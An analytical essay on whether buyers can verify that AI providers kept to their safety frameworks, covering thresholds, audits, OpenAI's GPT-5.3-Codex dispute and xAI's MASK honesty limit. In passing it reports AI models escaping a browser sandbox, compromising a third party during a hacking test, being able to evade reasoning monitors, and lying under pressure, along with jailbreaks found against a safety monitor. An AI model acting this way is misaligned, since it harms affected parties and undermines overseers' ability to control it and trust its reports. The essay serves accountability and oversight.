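# Can enterprise buyers verify that an AI provider kept to its own safety thresholds?

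## What a buyer would need to verify

A handful of companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models, and most of them publish a safety framework. The framework lists dangerous abilities a model might develop, such as skill at hacking or designing biological weapons, and commits the company to stronger safeguards, or to a halt, once a model has them. The many businesses that buy access to these models rarely see the provider's internal work, so they mostly rely on trust that it kept its commitments.

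An insurer might plan to use such a model in claims handling, where it would read repair estimates and medical reports, draft letters and propose payments. The insurer's risk officer would have a system card, which is the safety report that a provider publishes with a model. She would also have a certificate showing that an outside firm examined the provider's information security (a SOC 2 report would serve much the same purpose) and a contract in which the provider promises to follow its published safety policies. Before the model goes live, she would have to sign a statement that the provider kept to its own safety thresholds. That statement could be false even if all three documents were accurate.

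### Thresholds, safeguards and filters

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first safety framework in September 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the research organisation METR. All twelve frameworks include safeguards for released models. Only nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must take further action.

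OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two such levels. "High" covers abilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" covers abilities that could open unprecedented ones. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, while one that reaches Critical needs them while OpenAI is still developing it.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is the first model the company has classified as Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two ways a model can meet the hacking threshold. The model must be able either to find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. In expert-led trials, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the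 underlying machine. OpenAI concluded from this and other evidence that the model met the threshold, which triggered the safeguards: training to refuse harmful requests, automated filters, tighter limits for accounts that look risky, and monitoring that can halt unauthorised actions by the model.

Engineers also use the word "threshold" for the trigger level of a filter, which is different from a capability threshold. A filter is typically a separate model that scores each request or reply for likely harm and blocks whatever scores above the trigger level. Anthropic, for instance, planned filters in 2024 that would revise the score while the reply was still being generated. Staff can adjust a trigger level without changing the capability threshold. The insurer will notice the filters rather than the capability threshold. OpenAI warns Astra's customers that its checks can pause or stop legitimate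 work, including long tasks with no obvious link to hacking, and that a task running through its programming interface will simply stop. If a batch of storm-damage claims halts halfway, the officer learns that a filter is running, but not whether OpenAI judged Astra's abilities correctly.

### Five claims in one sentence

The officer's statement that the provider respected its thresholds contains five claims:

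1. Precision: the threshold is exact enough for people to recognise a breach.
2. Testing: the provider tested the model properly and placed the result on the correct side of the threshold.
3. Safeguards: the required safeguards were in force throughout.
4. Identity: the model and settings that the customer used were the ones that the provider tested.
5. Disclosure: the provider disclosed its breaches and exceptions.

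A buyer can verify the other claims only if the thresholds are precise, and those in frameworks generally are not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that frameworks typically lack explicit numerical thresholds, unlike the rules in aviation or nuclear power. Microsoft rates a model partly by whether it gives "meaningful uplift" to someone building a weapon, and OpenAI's test for Critical depends on how many systems count as "many". Two experts with complete knowledge of a model could disagree about whether it had crossed such a threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) admits that the company cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide this.

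Safety policies also change. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect in February 2026, and the company had revised it four times by 8 July. An insurer that signed a contract in March would need to know which of the five versions its provider had promised to follow. One revision came after readers complained that the threshold for automated research could mean either twice the progress in AI or twice the productivity of researchers. The dispute over OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex was also partly about ambiguous wording. When a threshold is this ambiguous, the insurer can hardly ever show a breach, because some reading of it will permit whatever the provider did.

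Even if the threshold is exact, the provider must still find out how capable the model is, and a test shows only the capabilities that testers manage to draw out, a process called elicitation. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that some of its evaluations had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought a serious underestimate unlikely. Tests can also overestimate capability. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the material in training, so it built a new set of 20 recently disclosed flaws.

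Then somebody has to decide what the results mean. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report the company's own argument that its earlier policy gave it a reason not to declare a threshold reached, since doing so would bring costly safeguards or even a pause. An error at this stage is hard for the insurer to catch, because a provider that sincerely believes the model is below the threshold can add no safeguards and still break none of its later promises. The insurer could then have a model with undetected hacking ability one connection away from its payments system.

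Safeguards have to stay on after launch, but a system card mostly covers the launch itself. Anthropic commits either to keep its practices in line with what it has published or to report notable departures, generally in its next Risk Report, which comes out every three to six months. It could therefore disclose in the winter that a filter was off for two weeks in August and still have kept its commitment. Safeguards can also cover less than a reader assumes. OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its internal monitoring had not covered every run in which a model had tools. It widened the monitoring after the "Hugging Face incident", in which agents taking a hacking test compromised a third party's systems. However good the system card is, if a required safeguard lapsed while the insurer's claims were going through, the officer's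 statement was false for those weeks.

Even when everyone is honest, identity can fail because the system tested may not be the one the buyer uses. OpenAI notes that its exploit results for Astra reflect Daybreak Blue, a form of access meant for defensive security work, and not the default production configuration. This is reasonable because a test of dangerous ability should use the model at its least restricted. But the insurer uses its own instructions, document store and connected software, so evidence that the safeguards work has to come from a similar setup. If the provider also sends some requests to a cheaper version at busy hours, the card, though accurate, describes a different product from the one the insurer has.

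Finally, a buyer would need to verify that the provider discloses bad news. In its 2024 notice, for example, Anthropic reported finishing some evaluations three days late, in addition to the weak elicitation, and judged that none of the lapses posed more than minimal risk. Under its current policy, the company promptly tells the board about a substantiated breach that carries a material safety risk, and "may" tell the public. So if the insurer hears nothing, it cannot tell whether there were no breaches or the provider did not publish them. This also weakens the other claims, because an officer who cannot watch the provider every day relies on it to tell her when something has changed.

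All five claims have to be true at once. A buyer who is 90% sure of each, and whose doubts are independent, should be about 59% sure that all five are true (0.9⁵). In practice, a provider that is careless about tests is probably careless about filters too. This kind of correlation raises the combined figure, but never above the buyer's confidence in the weakest claim.

### Attestation, review and assurance

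Much of what a provider can offer her is called attestation, a word with two unrelated meanings here. A vendor attestation is the provider's formal statement that something about its product or conduct is true, whether or not anyone outside has checked. A hardware attestation is a record of which software a processor is running, signed by the processor, and a customer can check the signature remotely. A vendor attestation can cover all five claims, but each depends on the provider's honesty. A hardware attestation depends on that much less, but it can support only the claim about identity and perhaps part of the one about safeguards, and it can't show that a threshold is clear or that the testers were competent.

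*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "verification" for confirming that a specific claim or commitment is true, and "evaluation" for measuring or characterising a model or the organisation behind it. The officer needs verification to find out whether the provider ran the hacking tests listed in the card. The tests themselves are evaluations, because they measure how well the model hacks. A provider can commission many excellent evaluations without showing that it acted on the results.

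Following a framework is also different from having a good one. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) defines a compliance review as an outsider's check on whether a company adheres to its framework. An adequacy review assesses whether the framework, and the way the company applies it, is good enough to control the risk. A provider with a lax framework can easily pass a compliance review. The officer's statement is about compliance, though her policyholders would presumably care more about adequacy.

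Few frameworks provide for much review of either compliance or adequacy. Anthropic commissions an outside compliance review about once a year, but it covers only procedure, not whether the measures worked. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which itself judges adequacy, graded companies on their commitments to external audit. G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, scored highest with 90%. Anthropic received 75%, OpenAI 50%, and Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI 10% each. Even a full compliance review can go wrong. Homewood and colleagues point out that a reviewer who wants to keep a large client has a reason to pass it, and that vague commitments may prevent an honest reviewer from reaching any verdict.

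Auditors in other fields also tell readers how much confidence a conclusion deserves. Limited assurance means, roughly, that a modest amount of work turned up nothing wrong. Reasonable assurance means that the auditor did enough work to affirm the claim, though without certainty. Brundage and colleagues extend this into a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, for frontier AI companies.

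| Level | Duration | Access | Can detect | Can miss | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Typically a few weeks | Queries to several versions of one system, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that appear under standard tests; glaring gaps in documents; basic safeguard failures | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; any intentional concealment | Achievable now |
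| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial view of the model's workings; samples of logs; decision records; staff interviews | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked results | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, ongoing | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself, or collusion among several parties | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
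| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, on the assumption that the company may be cheating | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware attestation and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including hidden training runs | Wholly new ways of evading checks; a compromised chip supply | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, it described AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible. Its dates for those two levels assume large investments that would have had to begin soon afterward.

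The important step for the insurer is from AAL-1 to AAL-2. An auditor at AAL-1 largely accepts the company's statements without checking them, and might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2 the auditor reruns a sample of the company's own tests, checks that the model being examined is the one in service, and can confirm that the company followed its release procedure for that model. This comes close to what the officer has to sign, at least for the period and areas sampled. An AAL-2 audit doesn't make the company's thresholds more precise, so if a threshold is vague, the auditor's finding about it will be too.

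Cost is the other obstacle. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. Hardly any customer would pay that much to vet one supplier or be able to demand the necessary access. Brundage and colleagues expect buyers to rely on shared audits instead, as they came to do with cloud computing. The provider, its customers acting together, or a legislature would still have to initiate the audit, as Illinois has done by making an annual audit compulsory.

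### An audit of one system

An audit can mislead even if it is right about everything the auditors examined. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating a part as enough to judge the whole. A frontier company runs many systems, including public products, previews for partners, versions adapted for single customers and internal tools with wider permissions. If the auditors examined only the flagship chat product, their findings may not apply to the customised version in the insurer's claims department.

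A subtler problem is that a model's behaviour can change while the model file stays the same, because behaviour also depends on the standing instructions, the filters, the tools the model can use, the sources it searches and the rules that route requests among models. A small change, such as a new tool, a looser trigger level, or different routing for some users at some hours, can invalidate a finding that was correct when it was made. This problem, called configuration drift, is the one most likely to affect the insurer, because its system will run for years on a service that the provider keeps adjusting.

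Parts that are each sound can also be unsafe in combination. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat window may still assist when software splits the same job into a long series of innocent-looking steps. A company with a well-guarded public service may store the model's files behind weak internal security, and a thief who takes them can run the model with no filters at all. The authors therefore want auditors to assess the company as a whole, and they want each finding to state its conditions and lapse when those conditions change. Such an audit is more intrusive and expensive, but the statement the officer is signing makes it relevant even to an insurer whose claims never touch the provider's laboratories. Frameworks commonly cover the security of model files and the handling of models still in development, so a provider can breach its thresholds in a part of the business that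 no customer uses.

### The weight of the provider's own word

Without such an audit, the officer has only what the provider publishes about itself. Brundage and colleagues briefly give an economic reason to discount it. A careful provider pays for thorough tests, strong filters and delayed releases, while a careless one can publish much the same statements for less. Suppose the officer thinks that seven providers in ten are careful. If careful and careless providers are equally likely to issue a reassuring system card, reading one should not change her estimate. A statement is informative only to the extent that careless firms would find it harder to make. The result is what economists call adverse selection, in which buyers who cannot tell careful firms from careless ones will not pay more for care, and careful firms bear a cost that their rivals avoid.

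Providers can reply that false statements have consequences. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Public promises are also riskier to break. Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic had released a model despite its former commitment to pause without adequate safeguards, it would have drawn heavy scrutiny and possibly the attention of regulators. Providers also know things that nobody else can know. An outsider probably could not have discovered, for example, that OpenAI's internal monitoring had gaps. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra's release, includes the unflattering finding that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and could evade the company's monitors under adversarial conditions.

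The officer's own arithmetic partly supports the reply, because a careless firm is less likely to look for such a weakness and less likely to publish it. She should therefore give more weight to an admission against interest than to a page of reassurance. But fear of exposure works only where exposure is likely, and the providers' case is weaker on that point. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that outside checks on whether companies follow their frameworks remain limited, partly because public information is scarce and no standardised external audit exists. A lapsed filter or an unreported exception is hard to detect from outside the company, and courts would have difficulty enforcing a vague threshold.

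Anthropic handles its statutory duties in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, as Williams and Freund note, and describes the *Responsible Scaling Policy* as voluntary. If the officer's contract binds the provider to "its published safety policies", the clause could refer to either document, so she should settle which one before she signs.

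## OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and tests software and can work through long tasks on its own. Chief executive Sam Altman announced it as the company's first model to hit "high" for cybersecurity. *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the launch came with unusually tight controls. Paying ChatGPT users could use the model for everyday programming, but OpenAI delayed full access through its programming interface and limited the riskiest security work to vetted professionals. Within five days a watchdog group had accused the company of breaking its own safety framework and, by doing so, violating a California law that took effect in January.

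The accusation turns on two documents, the framework and the model's system card. Both are public, so a customer could check it herself.

### What "High" required

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks. A model can do that by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. For such a model, the framework requires strong security for the model, safeguards against misuse before outsiders get access, and "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment".

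Misuse means that a person, such as a criminal hacker, does harm with the model. Misalignment means that the model does harm its developers never intended, such as by deceiving staff, sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company. Internal deployment is use by OpenAI's own employees. A model that hacks well is a particular worry there because it might break the software meant to contain and monitor it.

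OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it was "activating the associated safeguards". It describes the misuse safeguards at length. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests. A fast classifier flags anything related to security, and a slower reasoning model then assesses how dangerous it is and can block it. OpenAI also gives accounts strikes, requires heavy users of risky functions to prove their identity, and sends some risky requests to a weaker model.

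OpenAI had much less to report on misalignment. It had been monitoring models in internal use for five months, and the system covered all internal Codex use that ran on standard software. But the monitoring was asynchronous, so it did not stop an action while it was happening. OpenAI conceded that this protection was not "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks". A Safeguards Report is the internal document in which the company argues that its measures have reduced a risk far enough. In a note at the end of the same passage, OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that its framework was ambiguous, because readers might think that any High cybersecurity model needed misalignment safeguards for internal use. The company said it had meant to require them only when the hacking ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to carry out a long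 plan without human direction.

### The allegation and the answer

*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the objection from the Midas Project, which tracks whether AI companies keep their safety promises. The group argued that OpenAI had classified the model as High and that its framework ties misalignment safeguards to that level, but that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release. Breaching the framework would also violate SB 53, with fines that could run into millions of dollars. The group added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

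A spokesperson told Nolan that OpenAI was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". The spokesperson said that the model had gone through the full testing and governance process, that it had shown no long-range autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts had confirmed this result. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Calvin and reported that Steven Adler, who had looked into the matter separately, also found OpenAI's explanations unconvincing.

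### Testing the two readings

In OpenAI's framework, the words "in conjunction with" appear in the same table row as the disputed requirement, but in the column that describes risks. According to that column, a High model that also has long-range autonomy, and that could get around sandboxes and monitoring, might undermine OpenAI's ability to manage every other risk. The requirement itself is in the safeguards column, which does not mention autonomy.

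OpenAI can make a reasonable case from this. The safeguards column is headed "guidelines", and under another part of the framework, staff are meant to choose safeguards by first working out how a risk could plausibly arise in a given deployment. If a misaligned model can do severe damage only when it can act alone for a long time, and this one can't, it doesn't need safeguards against that damage.

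But the column does include other conditions. The misuse safeguards apply "for external deployment" and the misalignment safeguards "for large-scale internal deployment", so a condition about autonomy would have taken only a few more words. At least one outsider read the text as the critics do long before anyone had a stake in the answer. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post from April 2025, lists misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment among the things that High cybersecurity triggers, although it adds "probably".

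A second table in the framework provides inconclusive evidence against OpenAI. It covers abilities that the company is still studying, and its entry for long-range autonomy lists a "misalignment" safeguards report if a model is High in any tracked category. But the column is headed "Potential response", which may mean a response to autonomy once it has appeared. Without that condition, every model rated High in biology would need a misalignment report, even though the main table lists no misalignment safeguards for biology.

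The appendix on misaligned models is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's February reading. There OpenAI lists five arguments it could use to show that it has the risk under control, and says that one or more of them may be enough. One is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", to be supported by tests showing that the model cannot act alone in the way the company fears. Lack of autonomy is therefore one way to meet the requirement, whereas under the February reading it would be a reason the requirement did not apply. The appendix is only illustrative, but it fits the critics' reading better.

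The difference matters because it determines who has to prove what. On the critics' reading, OpenAI could still have released GPT-5.3-Codex without new monitoring if it had written a report arguing that the model lacked autonomy and had backed the argument with good tests. But OpenAI acknowledged in the card that it had no "robust evaluations and thresholding for long-range autonomy" and was relying on proxies such as TerminalBench, which measures how well a model completes tasks at a computer's command line.

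The critics have the better reading, though a reasonable person could hold OpenAI's. Even on its own reading, OpenAI's position depends on the model lacking long-range autonomy, and the evidence on that was mixed. To meet the framework's demanding definition of such autonomy, the model must be able to carry out something like a serious cyberattack from start to finish with nobody directing it. Irregular, an outside security company, gave the model a set of multi-stage attack scenarios called CyScenarioBench, and it solved none of them. But OpenAI wrote that the model's results in simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation watched it make progress on hard security tasks over tens of hours.

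OpenAI could not rule out that the model had High hacking ability, so it assumed that it did. It could not properly measure the model's autonomy either, but it proceeded as if that ability were absent. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI should have been as cautious about autonomy as it was about hacking. I expect OpenAI to find this harder to answer than the argument about wording, because it doesn't depend on rejecting the company's own account of what the framework means.

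The legal claim depends on which OpenAI framework applied under the California law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that it, and not the *Preparedness Framework*, is the company's framework under that law. It describes a hacking tier much like High but promises only "appropriate" mitigations, with no specific duty to add misalignment safeguards. If it was in force on 5 February, OpenAI could have broken the *Preparedness Framework* without breaking its legal duty to follow a published one. OpenAI's spokesperson did not raise this point in Nolan's report. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is undated, so a customer can't tell from it which text applied.

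### What happened afterwards

Nobody with authority appears to have settled the dispute. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article on the Midas Project's findings, Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to resolve such a question before a model ships. California's attorney general could take it up after release, but that office told Nolan in February that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No enforcement action over the release seems to have become public by early December 2026, which leaves open whether the office investigated.

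The argument resumed in July after the Hugging Face incident. The models involved had reportedly worked alone for days, which would seem to meet OpenAI's own condition. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, quoted the Midas Project's founder asking where the safeguards were now. The incident involved different models, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy in February, but it does make the missing autonomy tests look more serious. So does OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which disclosed that a model built for long tasks had failed during limited internal use in ways that its pre-release tests had not caught.

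OpenAI's practice has since moved towards what the critics wanted. When it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, it began monitoring for misalignment whenever the model was used as an agent, including in training, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company was monitoring all internal deployments that use tools. OpenAI also asked California to legally require monitoring during development, Fortune (2026) reported.

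OpenAI has been slower to revise the wording. In February it promised to make the clause's meaning more explicit in future versions of the framework. In August it still said it "will evolve" the document, and on 1 September it announced Astra's Critical rating with a link to its page on the April 2025 version. It is not clear whether OpenAI has reworded the clause since then.

### What a careful customer could find out

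In an afternoon with the two documents, the insurer's risk officer could have found the classification, the list of safeguards and the mismatch between the framework's table and the card's note. She would also have found openly reported weaknesses. Testers whom OpenAI had engaged to attack the reasoning monitor spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which get past a safeguard on many different requests, and found six complete and 14 partial ones. In a separate exercise, testers found 132 cases that the monitor should have blocked but didn't. The UK's AI Security Institute took only about ten hours to build a jailbreak that succeeded on roughly 78% of a set of forbidden requests when given up to 200 tries at each.

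OpenAI judged that the jailbreaks were no reason to delay the release, because other safeguards backed up the monitor and OpenAI would fix the gaps. That may be right, but a buyer could not check it. The full Safeguards Report is internal, and the published summary leaves out details an attacker could use. The summary gives test results from before the launch but no record of how the safeguards performed on real traffic. The monitor caught 77.8% of the risky user prompts in a deliberately difficult test set, but a buyer can't work out from that figure what share of real attacks it stops.

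The test data are just as hard to obtain. OpenAI based the High classification on three kinds of test: professional hacking puzzles, a set of flawed web applications called CVE-Bench, and simulated networks that the model had to break into. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 12 of the 15 network scenarios, against eight for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI said the predecessor had stayed below High because it was not consistent enough. On CVE-Bench, the test that OpenAI links to consistency, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87%. With 34 challenges and three runs of each, that gap is about three attempts out of 102. If CVE-Bench was what separated the two models, a tiny difference in results determined whether High safeguards were needed. The card's text gives no pass mark, so an outsider cannot tell whether this was the case.

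The buyer also couldn't find out who made the decision, beyond the names of committees. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff makes recommendations, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides. The company's leadership appoints the group's members and can act without them. A board committee can review the leadership's decisions, and the full board can reverse them. The card reports that the advisory group found the misuse safeguards sufficient, but it doesn't show whether any member disagreed or whether the board's committee looked at the question of autonomy.

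### "We cannot rule it out"

OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had High hacking ability but could not rule it out, and so would treat the model as High. This is the sensible way to handle doubt about safety, and even Mowshowitz praised it, but it makes the testing claim harder for a buyer to verify.

An outside team can test a claim that a model can break into well-defended systems, but hardly any outside result could contradict "We cannot rule it out", because that statement describes the provider's own uncertainty. Irregular found that the model solved none of the CyScenarioBench challenges, which is compatible with the statement, but a perfect score would have been too. To check the statement, an outsider would need to see all of OpenAI's evidence and know how much doubt the company tolerates. A 20% chance that the model is High might be enough to trigger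 the safeguards, or a 2% chance might be. The framework gives no figure and leaves the matter to "holistic judgment".

The officer should worry more about the models that OpenAI ruled out as High, because those can be sold without High safeguards. OpenAI considers strong results on all three tests necessary but not sufficient for High, so a model that misses one pass mark doesn't qualify. OpenAI's cautious decision about GPT-5.3-Codex therefore gives her little assurance about GPT-5.2-Codex, which may have missed a pass mark by a few attempts.

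The precautionary label also makes it less clear what the provider owes. Under the framework, a capability review can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, that it has not, or that the company needs to do more research, but "treated as High" is not a listed outcome. OpenAI did not argue that this label exempts it from any of the duties attached to High, but a customer who relies on the framework in a contract would want an explicit statement that they all apply.

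### The five claims

The record partly supports the testing claim. OpenAI ran serious hacking tests, brought in outsiders and erred on the side of caution, but it acknowledged that it could not measure autonomy well. The officer could be fairly confident that the measures against misuse existed at launch, because outside testers had attacked some of them, but she had no evidence that they stayed in place afterwards. The misalignment monitoring fell short of what OpenAI would have accepted in a Safeguards Report, so if the critics' reading is correct, the safeguards claim was false on the day of release.

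This episode also partly supports relying on disclosure. OpenAI itself published the shortcoming on launch day, and the Midas Project could hardly have made its case without that information. But OpenAI presented the shortcoming as a clarification rather than an exception to its rules, and the officer could not know what else OpenAI had left out.

The record does not show which model answered a particular customer's request. Irregular tested a "near-final, representative version" of GPT-5.3-Codex, and the paid testers attacked the monitor while it was attached to older models, the last of them GPT-5.2-Codex.

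The wording is not precise enough, at least for the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI itself called it ambiguous, and the officer would have had to choose a reading before she could sign her statement.

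## xAI's numerical limit on dishonest answers

OpenAI and its critics could argue over GPT-5.3-Codex because the wording of OpenAI's framework was ambiguous. xAI, which makes the Grok models, wrote a rule that leaves much less room for argument. Its *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated 20 August, made deployment conditional on "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", a public test of whether a model lies under pressure. Anyone who can send questions to a model can run MASK, so the insurer's risk officer could, unusually, measure the result herself. Within about a week, xAI released a model that had exceeded the limit by a wide margin.

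### How MASK separates lies from mistakes

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) sets out a way to tell whether a model that gives a false answer is lying or doesn't know the true one. Each example concerns a fact with a known answer, such as the 2020 US poverty rate of 11.4%. The tester first sends a pressure prompt, a task in which a false answer would be useful, such as writing a press statement for someone who wants the figure to look low. The tester then asks about the same fact neutrally three times, and adds two indirect questions if the answer is a plain yes or no. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. A second model records which answer each reply gives, and a program compares the answer under pressure with the belief.

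By this measure, a model that answers 11% when asked neutrally and 4% under pressure has lied, while one that answers 4% both times is wrong but honest. Only outright contradictions count as lies, not dodging the question under pressure or lacking a stable belief, so a low dishonesty rate doesn't mean that a model is usually candid. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest dishonesty rate of the ten models that Ren and colleagues listed in early 2025, at 26.6%, but no model in their main comparison was explicitly honest on more than 46% of the examples.

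Only two of those ten models, Grok 2 at 63.0% and DeepSeek-V3 at 53.5%, would have exceeded xAI's limit. xAI did not explain in the framework why it set the limit at one half.

### Honesty or dishonesty?

Gallagher reports that Grok Code Fast 1, released in August 2025, had a "MASK score" of 71.9%, and that Grok 4.1 Thinking later had an "honesty rate of 49%, just below the threshold". The second description can't be right, because a model that was honest 49% of the time by xAI's formula would have been dishonest 51% of the time and exceeded the limit.

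xAI's own documents settle the matter. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) labels 71.9 a "MASK dishonesty rate", and xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) uses the same label for 0.49. Grok 4.1 Thinking therefore passed by one percentage point, and the version that answers without reasoning first passed with 46%. Both did worse than the earlier Grok 4, at 43%, although xAI wrote in the same card that honesty training had lowered the rate at which Grok 4.1 lies. Presumably it was comparing the model with an earlier stage of its own training.

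### The exemption for a coding model

xAI acknowledged the 71.9% but said that it did not "currently pose serious concerns". The company had built Grok Code Fast 1 to write and edit software, and did not expect many people to use it as a general assistant. It also suggested that the high rate might come partly from safety training that taught the model to answer everything except clearly prohibited requests.

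*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a blog post published in the following weeks, objects that the limit applied "full stop, not conditional on capabilities or use case". Gallagher adds that the limit is meant to address loss of control over a model, which is arguably a greater danger when the model acts on its own than when it chats. The exemption is also undermined by xAI's model card, where the company explains that it ran the usual evaluations because customers can use the model for general chat through the API.

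xAI had a better argument available. Elsewhere in the framework it allowed that, for some types of release, the expected benefits might outweigh the risks that a benchmark identifies. That could cover a coding model. But xAI did not invoke this clause in the card or describe any benefits to weigh, and a clause so broad could excuse almost any failed test. The critics are right about the limit itself. At most, the clause turns a breach into an exception that xAI never documented.

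### What 1,000 questions can settle

xAI ran MASK on its 1,000 public questions. A different thousand of the same kind would have given a slightly different rate, and the usual 95% margin for this sampling error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured rate and n the number of questions. Near 50%, with 1,000 questions, it comes to about 3.1 percentage points.

The table applies this calculation to xAI's results from 2025, assuming 1,000 questions for each model. It includes Grok 4 Fast, for which Microsoft's model catalogue page, *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, lists separate rates with and without reasoning.

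| Model and setting | Dishonesty rate | 95% range | Against the 50% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 43% | 39.9–46.1% | Below |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | 46% | 42.9–49.1% | Below, narrowly |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 47% | 43.9–50.1% | Too close to call |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 49% | 45.9–52.1% | Too close to call |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 63% | 60.0–66.0% | Above |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | 69.1–74.7% | Above |

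Grok Code Fast 1 exceeds the limit by about seven times the margin of error, but Grok 4.1 Thinking's true rate could be above or below the limit. Shrinking the margin to one percentage point would take about 9,600 questions (1.96² × 0.25 / 0.01²). Even then, if the true rate were exactly 49%, a tester would fail to rule out 50% about half the time. An 80% chance of ruling it out would take about 19,600 questions. MASK has 1,500, and its makers withhold 500 of them.

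xAI could reply that the limit concerns the rate "on MASK", meaning these particular questions, so that roughly 490 lies in 1,000 is a pass whatever would have happened on others. That is a fair reading, but it makes the verdict depend on about ten answers, and a model's answers can vary from one run to the next.

The automated judge also makes mistakes. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched its verdicts 86.4% of the time. The errors cancel out if they are equally common in both directions, but if the judge is even slightly lenient, a model that scores 49% could actually be over the limit. The result for Grok Code Fast 1 is much more secure. Even if the judge made errors at the same rate and every error wrongly counted an answer as a lie, the model would still have lied on about 58% of the questions.

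### What a precise number costs

A provider can train its model on a public test's questions in order to pass it. The held-back examples are meant to catch this, since a model that had memorised the public questions should do noticeably worse on the held-back ones. Nothing in xAI's cards shows that it trained on the questions. But scores can change a lot without a new model. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers raised the honesty score of Meta's Llama 3.3 from 53.6% to 81.2% by adjusting its internal activity as it wrote. The gains were largest on simple facts and smaller on statistics, so a provider could improve the overall score while leaving some kinds of lying largely unchanged.

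Settings matter about as much. As the table shows, Grok 4 Fast passes or fails depending on whether it reasons before answering, and the framework did not specify which setting counts. xAI obtained Grok 4's 43% with a standing instruction to be honest. That instruction sharply reduces deception, according to xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), and it is a legitimate safeguard if every customer's requests carry it. If the insurer's own instructions replaced it, the published rate would not apply to the insurer's system.

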